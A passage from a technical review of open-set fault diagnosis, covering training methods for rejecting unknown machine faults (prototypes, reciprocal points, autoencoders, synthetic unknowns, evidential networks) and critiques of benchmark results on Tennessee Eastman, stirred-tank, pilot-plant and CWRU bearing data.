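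Even the modest AUROC for the rare types could be too high. All patients with rare seizures were new to the classifier, so a score could have detected an unfamiliar person instead of an unfamiliar seizure. The researchers had enough data to check this for two of the common types. When they held out generalised non-specific seizures, energy reached an AUROC of 0.60 on patients the network had never seen, but only 0.51 on patients whose other seizures had been in the training data. For focal non-specific seizures, the AUROC was 0.53 in both groups. A test on pumps would have the same flaw if every unknown fault came from a pump missing from the training set.

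## Training a classifier to leave room for unknown faults

No rejection score can recover information that the features have lost, so several families of methods change how the classifier is trained. Some shrink the regions that the known classes occupy and others try to keep more detail in the features, though these two aims can conflict.

### Compact classes

Ordinary training lets the region of each known class extend indefinitely. *SphOR* (2025) describes the alternative as reserving parts of the feature space for classes that may appear later. The most direct way is to give each class c a prototype, a point m_c in the feature space, and penalise distance from it:

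L = −log p_y + λ‖z − m_y‖²

Here z is a window's feature vector, y is its label, and λ is the penalty weight. After training, a window far from every prototype counts as unknown.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* that learned prototypes may settle where unknown inputs also land. One remedy is to fix each prototype in advance on its own axis of the logit space. For the pump, the prototypes could be (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), so a window with logits of 5, 5 and 0 would lie 7.1 units from the nearest prototype. According to Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, fixed prototypes outperformed those learned without further constraints.

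Supervised contrastive learning makes classes compact by comparing windows with each other. Song and colleagues use this loss for window j:

L_j = −(1/|P(j)|) Σ_{p∈P(j)} log [exp(z_j·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠j} exp(z_j·z_a/τ)]

P(j) contains the other windows with the same label, including randomly altered copies. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss pulls windows of the same class together and pushes windows of different classes apart.

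Suppose a bearing-fault window has a similarity (dot product) of 0.8 to another bearing-fault window, 0.6 to a misalignment window and 0.1 to a healthy one. With τ = 0.5, the first window's loss is 0.65. If training moves the three classes to points 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius one, the similarities become 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to 0.09.

Song and colleagues expect unknown faults to fall in the gaps between such clusters. But the loss is computed only on known windows, so it doesn't control where the network maps other windows. A network could reach the 0.09 by mapping every window with strong high-frequency vibration to the bearing-fault point. Cavitation would then map to the same point, and even the tightest threshold would accept it.

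Compactness can even make this more likely. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that the loss often moves all examples of a class to a single point. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that the minimum-loss solution with the smallest norm does this, though some others do not. It also shows that features that distinguish subclasses can appear early in training and then vanish. In the pump, the classifier could lose the impact timing that might have exposed cavitation. Both papers support adding the label-free form of contrastive learning, which helps preserve such details.

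Experimental results are mixed. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a penalty on distance from class centres to a network for CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC for unknown images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence, because five repetitions with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.0085. Ray also trained the final score on examples from two of the three unknown datasets. On the third, which contained new kinds of object, AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.896.

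*Know Yourself Better* (2024) found that networks trained on more classes learned more diverse features and detected unknown images better, although more classes also meant more training data. *Exploring Diverse Representations for Open Set Recognition* (2024) argues theoretically that diverse features reduce open space risk.

Song and colleagues tested the Hopfield score on bearing data with and without contrastive training. With it, AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.988 for one unknown fault but fell from 0.970 to 0.944 for another, and the other two were above 0.99 either way. The published average of 0.994 with contrastive training matches the average of only the first three faults. The average over all four is 0.982, compared with 0.972 without contrastive training. The fault whose AUROC fell appears to be the one they plot in two dimensions to show better separation, so such plots are a poor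 substitute for measuring the score.

### Points that stand for "not this class"

*Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) turned the prototype around. Each class k gets a reciprocal point P_k that represents everything outside the class, and a window belongs to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away. Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL), the later version by Chen and colleagues, measures distance as

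d_k = ‖z − P_k‖²/m − z·P_k

where m is the number of features. A softmax over γd_k, with a constant γ, gives the class probabilities. Suppose the pump has two features, γ is 1, and the reciprocal points are (−1, 0) for bearing fault, (0, −1) for misaligned shaft and (1, 1) for healthy. A window at (3, 0) has distances of 11, 5 and −0.5, so the classifier reports a bearing fault with a probability of 0.998. At (0, 0), the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the top probability is only 0.45.

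The training loss has two parts:

L = −log p_y + λ max(‖z − P_y‖²/m − R, 0)

The first part pushes known windows away from their own reciprocal point, and the second penalises them for going beyond a learned limit R. The known classes should therefore settle around the edge of a bounded region and leave the middle free. Healthy windows also have to move to the edge, which could help because the "healthy" class may otherwise be little more than the absence of fault patterns.

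The method assumes that unknown inputs activate few features and therefore lie near the middle. A severe unknown fault may instead produce a long feature vector, which ARPL does not reliably guard against. When we expand d_k, the term ‖z‖²/m is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the confidence can still approach 1 as the vector gets longer.

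The limit R applies only to training windows. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the distances of known classes from each other's reciprocal points, but not the distances of unknown inputs. They acknowledge that a simple generator can produce images that fool the classifier even when the images look quite different from the known classes. Vaze and colleagues also found that ARPL had almost no advantage over the maximum logit once both used a well-trained network.

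### Networks that rebuild their input

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. The code has to retain whatever matters for rebuilding, even if it doesn't help to tell the known classes apart. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, use this in a method called CROSR. They train one network for both tasks by adding the two errors:

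L = −log p_y + ‖x − x̃‖²

where x̃ is the rebuilt input. CROSR doesn't use the reconstruction error to reject inputs. Instead, it joins the logits o and the code q into one vector, measures its distance from the class mean, ‖[o, q] − μ_c‖, and passes this distance to OpenMax. If a cavitation window has the same logits as a typical bearing fault but its code differs by 4 units, OpenMax on the logits sees a distance of 0 and CROSR sees 4.

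The network takes a code from each of several layers, since a detail may be lost at any depth. The additional task only slightly reduced accuracy on the known classes, with 93.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.4% for the same type of network without it.

CROSR assumes that the details needed to rebuild known windows will also reveal unknown ones. Squared error gives most weight to the strongest parts of a signal. If irregular noise makes up only 1% of a window's energy, omitting it adds little to the loss, so a short code will probably leave it out.

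Class-specific semantic reconstruction (CSSR) does use the reconstruction error. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, train a separate small autoencoder A_c for each class, which rebuilds the features instead of the raw input. A prototype represents a class by a single point, while an autoencoder can represent it by a curved surface, which suits a bearing fault that changes as it gets worse. The class probabilities come from the errors:

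e_c = ‖z − A_c(z)‖₁, p_c = exp(−γe_c) / Σ_j exp(−γe_j)

The softmax again discards the overall level of the reconstruction errors. With γ = 1, a window with errors of 0.5, 2 and 3 gets a top probability of 0.77, and so does a window with errors of 5.5, 7 and 8, although no autoencoder reconstructs the second window well. The rejection score therefore has to include the error itself.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, combine the smallest error with the top softmax probability, giving both equal weight. They convert vibration from two directions into images. An orbit plot traces the path of the shaft, and recurrence plots show when each signal returns to an earlier value. Their data came from a simulation and a laboratory rig, and the table shows accuracy over known and unknown windows together:

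| Data and input | CSSR | OpenMax | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, orbit plot | 85.6% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Simulation, orbit and recurrence plots | 99.7% | 91.6% | 76.1% |
| Rig, orbit plot | 97.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Rig, orbit and recurrence plots | 99.0% | 97.0% | 79.9% |

CSSR was the most accurate method throughout, but the choice of input mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In the simulation, adding recurrence plots improved OpenMax by 24 percentage points, while switching from OpenMax to CSSR on orbit plots gained 18.

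Kim and colleagues tuned the methods on validation data that included unknown faults. In the simulation, one of these was oil whirl, an instability of the shaft in its oil film, and two of the three supposedly unseen test faults combined oil whirl with unbalance. The rig test was cleaner because the unknown fault was oil whirl in tuning and a shaft rubbing against a stationary part in testing.

### Unknown faults that reconstruct too well

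Rejecting windows by reconstruction error works only if the network reconstructs unknown faults poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can reconstruct inputs well even when they are arbitrarily far from the training data.

Suppose the pump's scaled vibration and temperature always rise together, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns the line through these points and rebuilds any input as the nearest point on the line. A mildly abnormal input of (1, 0.5) becomes (0.75, 0.75), with a mean squared error of 0.0625, and the detector flags it. But the detector accepts an input of (10, 10), ten times the normal maximum on both sensors, because it lies on the line and has an error of zero.

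Nonlinear autoencoders can behave the same way. Beyond the edge of the data, the ReLU units stop switching on or off and the network becomes affine, as in Hein and colleagues' proof about confidence. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched its two-number code for inputs that it rebuilt well. They found a shape that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s rebuilt a mixture of the two digits almost perfectly. A single autoencoder trained on all known fault classes might likewise accurately rebuild signals from a pump with both a worn bearing and a misaligned shaft. Training a separate autoencoder for each class should make such mixtures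 harder to rebuild, but each one can still accurately rebuild some inputs from outside its class.

These examples came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often real faults would go undetected. The failures also depended on the random starting weights and could disappear in one round of training and return in the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that nobody can accurately predict whether a given network will fail, and they recommend at least searching for such inputs before using it. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) describes the conditions for reliable detection as not yet well enough understood.

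### Invented unknowns

Training on noise images, or on an auxiliary collection as an extra class, gives the network examples of "unknown" that may look nothing like a machine fault. Other methods create examples closer to the known data. Chen and colleagues add a generative adversarial network to ARPL, in which a generator G turns random numbers v into images and a discriminator D tries to tell them from real ones. The generator maximises

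log D(G(v)) + βH

where H increases as the classifier's output gets closer to equal probabilities for all classes. The generator therefore looks for images that pass as real but belong to no class in particular. The classifier then trains to keep H high on these images.

Such generators are hard to train. Yoshihashi and colleagues note that G-OpenMax, an earlier method that generates unknown images for OpenMax, did not work on natural images other than handwritten characters. *Exploring Diverse Representations for Open Set Recognition* cites evidence that generative methods become much less accurate when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Unknown pump faults are also hard to recognize when they resemble known faults.

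*Soft Brownian offset* needs no adversarial training. Möller, Botache and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders*. The procedure is:

1. Train an autoencoder on known windows and compute their codes.
2. Pick one code q at random.
3. Move it by a random step, q ← q + d⁺(s/‖s‖ + n), where s gives a random direction, n is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and d⁺ sets the step size.
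4. Repeat step 3 until the nearest known code is at least d⁻ away. A softness setting allows some points to stop earlier.
5. Decode the result into a new signal.

The points should end up just outside the known data, including in the gaps between clusters, but they can overshoot when the code has many dimensions. The average step is about d⁺√(1 + D) long, where D is the number of dimensions in the code. In Möller and colleagues' time-series experiment, D was 20 and both d⁺ and d⁻ were 2, so a single step covered about 9 units.

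That experiment used sine waves as known data and sine waves with extreme frequencies as unknowns. A detector trained on the invented waves had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) about 1% below that of a detector trained on the true unknowns. A detector trained on points placed on a sphere around the data came within 2%, so the test gives little evidence of the value of the more elaborate procedure. The unknowns also differed from the known waves only in frequency, whereas a new machine fault can change the signal's shape.

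*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis via Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) adds synthetic samples to contrastive training as negative examples. If these samples appear only in the denominator of the contrastive loss, training pushes the known classes away from them without requiring them to form a class of their own. The ordinary contrastive loss lacks this effect, and adding the samples keeps the known classes out of only those regions where the samples lie.

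Diffusion models learn to turn noise into realistic data. Training adds a little noise to a signal in each of many steps, and a network learns to reverse the process:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε_t

Here β_t sets the amount of noise in step t, and ε_t is random. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FaultDiffusion*, first train such a model on plentiful normal data. They then freeze it and train a small additional module on a few examples of one fault. A further term in the loss should encourage variety, because generators with few examples tend to copy them. (The published formula adds this term to a loss that training minimises, which would reduce variety, so the intended sign is presumably negative.)

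The method needs recordings of the fault it generates, so it helps with rare known faults but can't supply a cavitation signal to a plant that has never recorded one. The generated windows are also easy to recognise as artificial. On a dataset with 15 fault types, their discriminative score was between 0.38 and 0.44. On the usual scale, 0 means that a classifier can't distinguish generated windows from real ones and 0.5 means that it always can, so a classifier was right about 88% to 94% of the time. The windows were still useful for training a fault classifier, which reached 89% accuracy with them, compared with 74% for the best competing generator. Each window had only 24 time steps, which would cover 2 milliseconds of vibration at 12,000 readings per second.

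Methods developed for images can also produce signals that no machine would generate. Xu and colleagues point out that a defect in an image is usually static and local, while a fault in a time series can change the whole sequence. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a bearing impact starts suddenly and dies away, so reversing it in time gives a vibration that builds up gradually and stops abruptly.

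Stretching a window in time can also make one fault look like another. If inner-ring damage causes 150 impacts per second and outer-ring damage causes 100, making an inner-ring window 50% longer gives it the impact rate of outer-ring damage. Changing the vibration signal but not the temperature signal may break the physical link between them. Kim and colleagues avoided augmentation to preserve the physical meaning of their signals.

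An implausible signal can still serve as an "unknown", but the network may learn to recognise signs of editing instead of a new fault. If an invented signal matches a harmless variation of a known class, training on it causes false rejections.

Even plausible invented faults cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Möller and colleagues generated 2,000 waves from codes of 20 numbers. Even if each number could only be "low" or "high", there would be about a million combinations, and 2,000 waves could cover at most 0.2% of them. The decoder limits coverage further because it learned to build signals only from known data. If that data contained no irregular noise, changing the code is unlikely to produce cavitation.

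### Classifiers that report an amount of evidence

A softmax output of one third for each class can mean that the evidence conflicts or that there is none. Evidential deep learning separates the two cases. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes, and *probly* (2026) gives the usual calculation:

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k/S, u = K/S

The numbers α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The *vacuity* u measures the lack of evidence and serves as the rejection score. For the pump's three classes:

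| Evidence for bearing fault, misalignment, healthy | Top probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 14, 13, 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A common loss adds three terms. With y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise,

L = Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)] + λ KL

The first term penalises wrong probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) explains that this term applies after the evidence for the correct class has been removed, so it penalises only misleading evidence.

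The method can fail because it assumes that an unknown fault will produce little evidence, yet it computes evidence from the same features as any logit. If cavitation has the features of a bearing fault, it gets the same 27 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.10. Distance from the training data can cause the same error. On the pump's earlier ray, the logits are 0.8t, 0.2t and −0.5t. If positive logits count as evidence, the vacuity is 3/(3 + t), which falls from 0.75 at t = 1 to 0.03 at t = 100, so the classifier assigns more evidence to windows that lie farther from the training data.

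The amount of evidence is also hard to interpret for known classes. If the probabilities p_k stay fixed, the second term of the loss always shrinks as S grows, so the training data don't set a natural level of evidence. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) criticises the approach on such grounds. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that the loss is smallest when the Dirichlet distribution shrinks to a single point, which would mean unlimited evidence. It still describes the method as a useful heuristic if regularisation and early stopping prevent this. The level of evidence then depends partly on training settings such as the KL weight, which *probly* sets to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

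In Ray's comparison, the evidential classifier detected noise better than the plain softmax score, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.914. It was worse at detecting new kinds of object, at 0.795 against 0.827. This may be partly because it was also less accurate on the known classes, at 82% against 87%.

For rotating machines, *Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbine Gearboxes Based on Transfer Learning* (Wei, 2024) combines evidential training with synthetic signals and a classifier that can abstain. The synthetic signals train the network directly to withhold a known label, but again they may not cover the unknown faults that occur in practice.

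None of the five families needs recordings of unknown faults for training, though some of the studies used them for tuning. Their other requirements differ:

| Family | Extra data | Labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact classes | None | Reliable class labels, with several varied windows per class | Little for prototypes; contrastive training compares all pairs of windows in a batch |
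| Reciprocal points | None | Reliable class labels | One additional point per class |
| Reconstruction | None | Class labels; enough windows per class if each has its own autoencoder | A decoder during training for CROSR; one autoencoder per class, also during use, for CSSR |
| Invented unknowns | None for soft Brownian offset; a few recordings of each generated fault for diffusion models | Class labels for known windows; invented ones need no manual labels | A generative model or autoencoder, plus training on the invented windows |
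| Evidential classifiers | None, unless combined with synthetic signals | Reliable class labels | About the same as an ordinary classifier, plus tuning of the KL weight |

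## Tests on simulated and pilot-scale process plants

Researchers often first test rejection methods for industrial signals on a simulated chemical plant, where they can cause any fault without damaging anything. The most popular simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model based on a real plant. Its five main units are a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). Together they turn four gases into two liquid products, G and H, and a by-product. The simulator provides 52 variables, including levels, concentrations and controller outputs, usually every three minutes.

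A second, much smaller simulation models a continuous stirred-tank reactor. The reactor is a single vessel, and a controller keeps its temperature constant by adjusting the flow of cooling water.

In both simulations, researchers know exactly when a fault starts, so they can label every window correctly. They can also adjust a fault's severity and repeat it with different random noise. The standard Tennessee Eastman dataset used in *Attention-enhanced spatiotemporal deep learning for predictive maintenance in oil and gas assets* contains 500 runs of each fault. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), ten copies of the plant ran side by side, with a fault in only one. The faults were weaker than in earlier studies, and monitoring based on principal component analysis, a standard linear method, detected none of them.

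### Why one fault forms several clusters

The Tennessee Eastman plant can run in six operating conditions, called modes, which differ in production rate and in the ratio of G to H. Each mode has its own normal flows, pressures and temperatures, so the same fault produces different signals in different modes. This is why fault 2 in Li and colleagues' experiments, a change in the composition of one feed, formed the two clusters that caused trouble for the Mahalanobis distance. Its windows separate by mode in both the features and the logits. Ordinary training does not penalize this separation, because the softmax can classify both clusters correctly as long as they are on the "fault 2" side of the boundary.

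Suppose one feature of a known fault is around 0 in one mode and around 10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Over both modes, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5.1. A typical window of the known fault is then about one standard deviation from the mean, while an unknown fault at 5 is exactly at the mean and looks more typical than any real example. If each mode has its own mean and standard deviation, the unknown fault is five standard deviations from both means.

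Li and colleagues' method uses this second approach:

1. A network extracts features from each window and classifies it. It combines convolutions of four different lengths, a recurrent layer that reads the window forwards and backwards, and an attention layer that gives some time steps more weight.
2. For each known class, the K-means++ algorithm divides the correctly classified training windows into as many clusters as there are modes.
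3. Each cluster gets its own mean, its own covariance matrix and its own Weibull distribution, fitted to the largest distances in that cluster.
4. A new window goes to the nearest cluster of its predicted class. If the rejection probability from that cluster's Weibull distribution exceeds a threshold, the method reports "unknown".

An extra term in the training loss pulls each window towards its cluster centre. The method requires the number of modes in the data, but not the mode of each window. If a fault has occurred in only one mode, K-means++ will still divide its windows into two clusters, although the split has no physical meaning.

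### Results on three plants

The Tennessee Eastman experiment has 18 tasks, one for each combination of six mode pairs and three held-out faults. The known classes are always healthy operation and the same 12 faults. The unknown fault is F6 (loss of feed A), F12 (random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water) or F20 (cause not given in the simulator's description).

The stirred tank's modes are three temperature setpoints, and its two held-out faults are gradual decays of process parameters. The third plant, a physical pilot facility at Wuhan University of Technology, controls the temperature of a heating loop through a condenser. Its data cover healthy operation, a blocked pump and a blocked condenser pipe, and each blockage served once as the unknown fault.

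Li and colleagues compared their method with six others. Four of them are maximum softmax, maximum logit, OpenMax and virtual-logit matching. KL matching compares a window's softmax output with the typical output for each class, and generalised entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability. The table shows average open-set accuracy:

| Method | Tennessee Eastman | Stirred tank | Pilot facility |
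|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 82.86% | 57.73% | 22.78% |
| Generalised entropy | 82.84% | 57.72% | 22.78% |
| KL matching | 78.57% | 60.57% | 22.80% |
| Virtual-logit matching | 73.87% | 65.22% | 99.46% |
| OpenMax | 73.15% | 70.73% | 47.76% |
| Maximum logit | 72.61% | 52.70% | 22.85% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.03% | 98.24% | 99.69% |

On Tennessee Eastman, every method had an average false rejection rate between 1% and 2%. The six comparison methods missed more than half of the unknown windows on average, while Li and colleagues' method missed 1.28%. Since the false rejection rates were similar, a stricter threshold can't explain the difference.

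The ranking of the other six methods depends on the plant. Maximum softmax is the best of them on Tennessee Eastman, OpenMax on the stirred tank and virtual-logit matching on the pilot facility. An engineer who chose from the Tennessee Eastman results alone would pick maximum softmax, which failed completely on the pilot facility. Most of the test windows there were unknown, and its 22.78% accuracy appears to be what a method would get by accepting all the unknown windows as known.

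Each pilot task had only two known classes, which may explain part of this failure. With two classes, the softmax score depended only on the difference between their logits, and a blocked pipe might not change that difference. Virtual-logit matching could still detect the blockage from the features.

### How much the held-out fault matters

Averaging the Tennessee Eastman accuracies separately for each held-out fault gives a different picture of the same results:

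| Method | F6 unknown | F12 unknown | F20 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 93.8% | 83.0% | 71.8% |
| Generalised entropy | 94.1% | 84.9% | 69.6% |
| KL matching | 94.2% | 76.2% | 65.4% |
| Virtual-logit matching | 95.3% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| OpenMax | 92.9% | 69.2% | 57.4% |
| Maximum logit | 92.2% | 67.3% | 58.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Accepting every unknown, with no other errors | about 93% | about 56% | about 56% |

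F6 looks like the easiest fault mostly because its tests contain so few unknown windows. Losing feed A typically makes the simulated plant shut down within hours, whereas F12 and F20 can continue for the full 70 hours after the fault starts. For modes 2 and 5, the published F6 accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of windows out of 3,895. Known windows should account for 3,640 of these, which leaves 255 for F6. F12 and F20 have 2,800 unknown windows each.

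Many unknown windows therefore went undetected despite the high accuracies for F6. Maximum logit scored 92.40% on F6 in modes 2 and 5. If it correctly classified 99% of the known windows it accepted, it detected only about 45 of the 255 unknown ones.

The pair of modes can affect results as much as the choice of unknown fault. With F12 as the unknown, virtual-logit matching reached 95.7% in modes 3 and 6 but only 55.4% in modes 2 and 5. Maximum softmax scored 93.5% on F20 in modes 3 and 6, and 56.9% in modes 1 and 2. The list of known faults was the same each time, so a test with one held-out class in one pair of modes is weak evidence for how a method will perform elsewhere. Li and colleagues' own method varied much less, with accuracies from 97.0% to 99.1% across all 18 tasks.

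### Shared runs and unequal tuning

Li and colleagues split the known windows 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. They don't say whether they kept neighbouring windows or whole runs together. Judging by the window counts, a new window starts at every three-minute reading, so a 20-reading window would share 19 readings with the next one. If the split was random, 96% of test windows had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. That overlap would make known windows easier to classify and accept than windows from a new run, especially for a method that draws tight regions around its training data.

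The same split could also make unknown faults easier to detect, as unfamiliar patients may have done for rare seizures. If the known test windows come from the training runs and the unknown ones from new runs, a score can separate them by run rather than by fault. The problem could be worse at the pilot facility, where two recordings may differ in ways unrelated to the blockage. In a simulation, researchers can easily avoid this by generating new runs of every known fault only for testing.

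It is also unclear how much effort went into the competing methods. Li and colleagues ran the tests themselves but don't report how they tuned the six methods or whether they all used the same network. They describe the rejection threshold only as predefined. These omissions matter because Vaze and colleagues found that better training of an ordinary classifier improved results far more than changing the score.

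### Where the improvement comes from

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of their method at a time and repeated the 18 Tennessee Eastman tasks:

| Version | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.03% | 97.04% |
| Batch normalisation only | 97.46% | 92.99% |
| Normalisation of each window by its own statistics only | 95.95% | 87.14% |
| Recurrent layer reads forwards only | 95.76% | 84.39% |
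| No distance term in the loss | 92.94% | 63.93% |
| No attention layer | 92.05% | 63.11% |
| One cluster per class | 89.94% | 56.52% |

The clusters made the largest difference, 8 points on average. But the version without them still beat maximum softmax by 7 points and OpenMax by 17. Like that version, OpenMax uses one mean and one Weibull distribution per class, so the 17 points must come from another difference, such as the network, the distance term or the use of features instead of logits. Removing the attention layer lowered performance by 6 points, although this layer has no direct role in rejecting windows.

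The benefit of the clusters is also uneven. With one cluster per class, the method did slightly better than the full version in 6 of the 18 tasks. Four other tasks account for about 85% of the total gain. In one of them, with F20 as the unknown in modes 2 and 5, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 98.4%. The clusters therefore seem to help mainly by preventing an occasional near-total failure, which an engineer could not foresee without recordings of the unknown fault.

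### Other studies of process data

Lou and Atoui (2023), in *Unknown Health States Recognition With Collective Decision Based Deep Learning Networks*, used separate Tennessee Eastman runs for training and testing, so no test window overlapped a training window. Fifteen faults were the known classes, and faults 3, 9, 15, 19 and 20 were the unknowns.

Their network has a separate yes-or-no output for each known class. The score for class k compares its probability p_k with those of the other K − 1 classes:

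S_k = log p_k − [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{j≠k} log p_j

A pump window with outputs of 0.9 for bearing fault and 0.01 for each of the other two classes gets a score of 4.5. If the other two outputs are 0.3, the score falls to 1.1, although the top output is still 0.9. The method rejects a window if its best score is below the threshold for that class. Lou and Atoui set each threshold so that 95% of the class's training windows pass, which requires no examples of unknown faults.

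| Version of the same network | Unknown windows detected | Known windows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, threshold 0.5 | 29.7% | 82.7% |
| Separate outputs, threshold 0.5 | 31.8% | 83.0% |
| Separate outputs with the combined score | 71.9% | 80.0% |

The separate outputs alone hardly helped. The large gain came when Lou and Atoui introduced the combined score and the class thresholds together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A softmax threshold stricter than 0.5 might have closed part of the gap.

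Accuracy on the known classes is low partly because some labels are wrong. In this dataset, the fault starts eight hours into each 48-hour test run, but Lou and Atoui used the entire run. About 15% of the windows are therefore labeled with a fault that hasn't started, which probably explains why only one known fault exceeded 85% accuracy with any method. They averaged the deep networks' results over ten training repetitions but tested each fault on only one of the 500 available runs.

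Both studies found that a softmax threshold misses a large share of unknown faults. Neither study tests the hardest case, which is telling a faint unknown fault from healthy operation. Faults 3, 9 and 15 are difficult because they barely disturb the plant, and *Attention-enhanced spatiotemporal deep learning for predictive maintenance in oil and gas assets* notes that some researchers leave them out. Li and colleagues also leave them out. Lou and Atoui include them, but their known classes do not include healthy operation, so their network can reject a faint fault because it differs from the 15 known faults, without having to distinguish it from a healthy plant.

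Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning*, instead use a single mean for all known classes. They train a network to match one part of a window's data with the rest, then measure the Mahalanobis distance to that mean. They set the threshold at a chosen quantile of the training distances. In tests on Tennessee Eastman and a physical multiphase flow facility, they report better performance than existing methods designed for a single task. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, a single mean should be risky in a plant with several modes, but these results suggest that the risk depends on how the network arranges its features.

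### What simulation leaves out

Simulated signals are cleaner than real ones. The Tennessee Eastman data come from deterministic equations with artificial noise added, and *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) calls them "considerably better behaved than real process data". *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) also warns that simulation alone does not capture the complexity, variability and noise of a real process. Until recently, the Tennessee Eastman data were the only openly available data on chemical processes. Researchers have since published recordings from a laboratory batch distillation plant and a small continuous one.

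The difference affects measured performance. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 anomaly detectors on Tennessee Eastman and two continuously operated pilot plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator. No detector was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the measure and the process. The benchmark tested only whether the detectors could tell normal from abnormal operation, which is easier than also naming the known faults. The near-perfect results at Wuhan are consistent with these lower scores, because the task there involved recognising only two kinds of blockage.

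Simulation also removes the scarcity of fault data that makes unknown faults a problem. Li and colleagues could generate up to 70 hours of each fault in each mode, while operators of a real plant would repair most faults long before then. With so much data, fitting a Weibull distribution to each cluster is easy, so the results don't show how well the method would work with one short recording of a rare fault.

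Finally, every "unknown" fault in a simulator is one that somebody has thought of and written into the equations. It can change only the simulator's variables, and the network has learned from those same variables. A real fault can involve physics that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulated pump will never cavitate if its equations do not include vapour bubbles, however many runs the researchers generate.

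## Tests on bearing rigs with seeded faults

In a laboratory rig, a real machine produces the vibration, so the data include physics that a simulator may leave out. Most open-set tests on rigs use rolling bearings, in which balls run between an inner and an outer ring and a cage keeps them apart. Researchers either damage one of these parts on purpose (a seeded fault) or run the bearing under harsh conditions until it fails. Both methods take time, so the datasets contain few bearings, which makes high scores hard to interpret.

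### The Case Western Reserve and Paderborn data

The most popular dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). CWRU's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes a 2-horsepower motor whose shaft runs in the test bearings. The researchers used electrical sparks to make a single pit, 7 to 40 mils (0.18 to 1.0 mm) across, in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. Accelerometers on the motor housing recorded the vibration at 12,000 or 48,000 readings per second.

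Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, point out that the dataset covers few bearings. Each combination of damaged part, pit size and end of the motor comes from a single bearing, run at four loads for about 10 seconds each. All the healthy data come from one pair of bearings. A study that uses three pit sizes at one end of the motor therefore has ten classes and ten bearings.

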